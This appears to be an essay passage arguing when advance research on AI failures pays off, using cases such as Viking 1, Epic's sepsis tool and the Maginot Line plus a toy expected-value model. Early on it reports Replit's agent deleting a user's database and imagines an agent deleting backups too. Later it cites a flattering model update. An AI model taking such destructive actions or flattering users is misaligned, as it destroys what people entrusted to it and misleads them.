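Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* describes how NASA lost contact with Viking 1, a probe that had worked on the surface of Mars for six years. Its engineers had designed it to accept software updates by radio. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect its ageing battery, but the update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed its antenna. The probe could no longer receive updates, including one that would have corrected the mistake.

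When Replit's agent deleted Jason Lemkin's database, he could recover the data because a rollback still worked. Suppose instead that an agent managed both a company's database and its backups, and deleted them all. The company could prevent this loss without any advanced theory by keeping a copy that the agent can't reach, but it would have to make that copy before the first deletion.

A permanent loss doesn't always justify years of research beforehand. In 1993 NASA lost the Mars Observer, which had cost $813 million, three days before it was due to enter Mars orbit. Yudkowsky acknowledges that NASA could still build other probes and learn from the accident. Research in advance matters most when the people who would have to learn from the failure might not survive it, or might lose the ability to correct the system.

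#### The failure stays hidden

Epic, a maker of hospital software, sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Narayanan and Kapoor report that the tool seemed accurate in Epic's internal validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a treatment for sepsis, so the tool was in effect predicting a diagnosis that somebody had already made.

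Doctors would notice a false alarm, but a case the tool missed would look like any other patient without an alert. To see the pattern, somebody had to compare the tool's predictions with what happened to the patients. Finding a hidden failure this way can take little work if the true outcomes eventually appear in records, but the hospital needs to arrange the comparison before relying on the tool.

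Leaded petrol was a much harder problem. It made engines run more smoothly, and Wentworth points out that a laboratory trial could not have revealed the harm to people, because that harm took decades of large-scale use to appear. A hypothetical AI product that slowly made its users worse at judging evidence would pose a similar problem. Researchers would need to measure people's judgement before the product became common, or they would have no unaffected group to compare with the users.

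#### Harm spreads faster than repair

In the Flash Crash of May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour, too quickly for any committee to diagnose the problem. Automated trading probably played a part. Regulators later introduced new curbs, including circuit breakers that pause trading when prices move too far.

This case supports both learning from failure and preparing for it. The market survived, and circuit breakers came afterwards. But they work only if they are already in place when prices fall, and nobody has to know the cause for them to work. Similarly, a developer can build an automatic stop into an AI agent without predicting which mistake the agent will make.

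When harm multiplies, small delays matter a great deal. Suppose a malicious program infects ten computers and the number doubles every hour. If engineers need 12 hours to stop it, it will reach about 41,000 computers. If they need 24 hours, it could reach about 168 million, roughly 4,000 times as many.

#### Many copies fail together

Narayanan and Kapoor use the worms that spread among Windows computers in the 2000s as an example of what can happen when many people depend on the same software, since every copy had the same weaknesses. They concede that the worms completely upset the balance between attackers and defenders for a brief time, and that 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. Companies then improved their defences with better patching, automated testing and rewards for people who reported flaws, and society coped, at a cost of billions of dollars.

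Shared software can make failures happen all at once without increasing their average number. If 100 hospitals each use a different scheduling system, and each system has a 1% chance of failing in a given year, we should expect one failure a year. If they all use the same system with a 1% chance of failing, the average is the same, but it comes from a 1% chance that all 100 fail together. When one hospital's system fails, the other 99 can take its patients, but no hospital can do this for the others when they all fail at once.

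Popular AI models resemble the shared system. OpenAI's flattering update, for example, reached hundreds of millions of people at about the same time. More research on the model is one answer, but a hospital could also keep a different system in reserve, or a developer could release each update to a few users first.

#### The research takes longer than the warning allows

Yudkowsky uses the fall of France in 1940 to answer people who say there will be many chances to learn about AI. France began building the Maginot Line, a chain of border forts, in 1929. The French military expected an attack through the Ardennes forest to take at least three days and probably a week, long enough to bring up troops. In May 1940 the German army got through faster than expected, and France was soon defeated. French soldiers fought German ones many times during the invasion, but they could not use what they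 learned to rebuild defences that had taken years to construct.

The case also shows that starting early isn't enough. France had eleven years and spent heavily, but prepared for the wrong attack. Its leaders had reportedly ignored war games suggesting that Germany might attack through the Ardennes.

If a remedy needs *r* months of research and a warning comes *w* months before the harm, the research has to begin at least *r* − *w* months before the warning. Invented facts in AI writing show how long *r* can be. Researchers had measured them by 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT, and developers still have no reliable cure. The warning time *w* can also be short, as in Project Glasswing, whose first partners had about nine weeks to repair their software before a model of the same class became generally available.

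### What an early start is worth

Suppose a failure does *h* = 10 units of harm a month from its first appearance until a remedy is ready, and the remedy takes *r* = 24 months of research. If researchers start when the failure appears, the total harm is *hr* = 240 units.

If they start *s* = 18 months earlier and study the right problem, the remedy is ready six months after the failure appears. The harm is then 60 units, so they save 180. But suppose there is only a *q* = 0.3 chance that they choose the right problem. The expected saving is

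q × h × min(s, r) = 0.3 × 10 × 18 = 54 units.

The formula uses the smaller of *s* and *r* because finishing the research before the failure appears already prevents all the harm, so starting even earlier has no added benefit.

It may also make the researchers' aim worse. Collingridge's dilemma implies that *q* falls as *s* rises, because people know less about a technology the earlier they study it. The last two columns show what happens if *q* falls at an invented rate:

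| Months early | Expected saving if *q* stays at 0.3 | *q*, if earlier guesses are worse | Expected saving with that *q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 18 | 0.60 | 36 |
| 12 | 36 | 0.45 | 54 |
| 18 | 54 | 0.30 | 54 |
| 24 | 72 | 0.20 | 48 |
| 36 | 72 | 0.10 | 24 |

With these figures, the best time to start is between 12 and 18 months early, and starting three years early is worse than starting six months early. Wildavsky's warning about premature anticipation and the case for early research can therefore both be right at different times before the same failure.

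The value of funding the research also depends on whether the developer would have done it in time anyway. If there is a 50% chance that it would not, the expected saving from the extra work is half of 54, or 27 units. That chance might be only 10% for a fault that drives away paying customers, giving an expected saving of 5.4 units, and 90% for harm to outsiders that doesn't affect the price, giving 48.6. If the research costs the equivalent of 36 units, it is worth funding only in the 90% case.

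Suppose the failure stays hidden for 12 months, so researchers who wait for it start a year late. Starting 18 months early then brings the remedy forward by 30 months in total, and the expected saving rises from 54 to 90 units before allowing for what the developer would have done.

But if the developer can withdraw the product within a month, the failure does only 10 units of harm whether or not research started early. The remedy isn't ready in the first month in either case, so an early start only lets the developer bring the product back sooner. Being able to stop harm without understanding its cause can therefore matter more than a long head start on research.

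#### Adding an irreversible loss

Suppose the failure also causes a single irreversible loss of 1,000 units 12 months after it first appears, unless the remedy is ready. Starting 18 months early on the right problem prevents this loss, because the remedy is ready six months after the failure appears. That adds 0.3 × 1,000 = 300 units to the expected saving, for a total of 354. A 50% chance that the developer would have done the work anyway halves this to 177 units, far more than the research costs.

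If the irreversible loss comes with the first failure, research must start at least 24 months before that failure to finish in time to prevent it. With *q* still at 0.3, starting 24 months ahead saves an expected 372 units, while starting 18 months ahead saves only 54, because most of the benefit comes from finishing before the first failure.

In practice, the irreversible loss is uncertain. In the version where it comes after 12 months, the research is worth its cost of 36 units if the loss has more than a 6% chance of occurring without a remedy. If the loss were 10,000 units, a 0.6% chance would be enough. Narayanan and Kapoor object to such calculations because nobody has a sound basis for the probabilities, and forecasters' guesses often differ by orders of magnitude. This is a strong objection, because anyone free to choose a disaster's size and probability can justify almost any project.

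The same applies to a developer who assumes that the probability is zero. An average also understates how ruin differs from smaller losses. A company that loses 10 units a hundred times can learn from each loss, but if it loses everything at once, it can't use what it learned.

When nobody knows which failure to expect, researchers can look for measures that help with many of them, such as automatic stops, separate backups and monitoring that does not rely on users' complaints. Suppose such a measure has an 80% chance of applying to the failure that occurs, but prevents only half of the harm that a remedy designed for that failure would. With the same 18-month start, it prevents 0.8 × 0.5 × 180 = 72 units of harm on average, compared with 54 for research aimed at one failure.
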